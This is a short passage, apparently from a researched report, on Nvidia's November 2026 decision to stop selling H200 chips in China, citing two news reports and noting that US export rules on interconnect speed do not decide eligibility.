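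On 17 November 2026 Nvidia's acting chief executive, Colette Kress, announced that the company would stop selling the H200 in China. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) notes that new US export rules had come out the day before. The decision seems to have been Nvidia's own, because a Bloomberg report carried by the Deccan Chronicle the next day, *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026), describes the sales as still having US approval. There is no sign that the November rules restored an interconnect threshold to 3A090. Under the January policy, exporters must report link speed and laboratories must check it, but it does not determine whether a chip can go to China.
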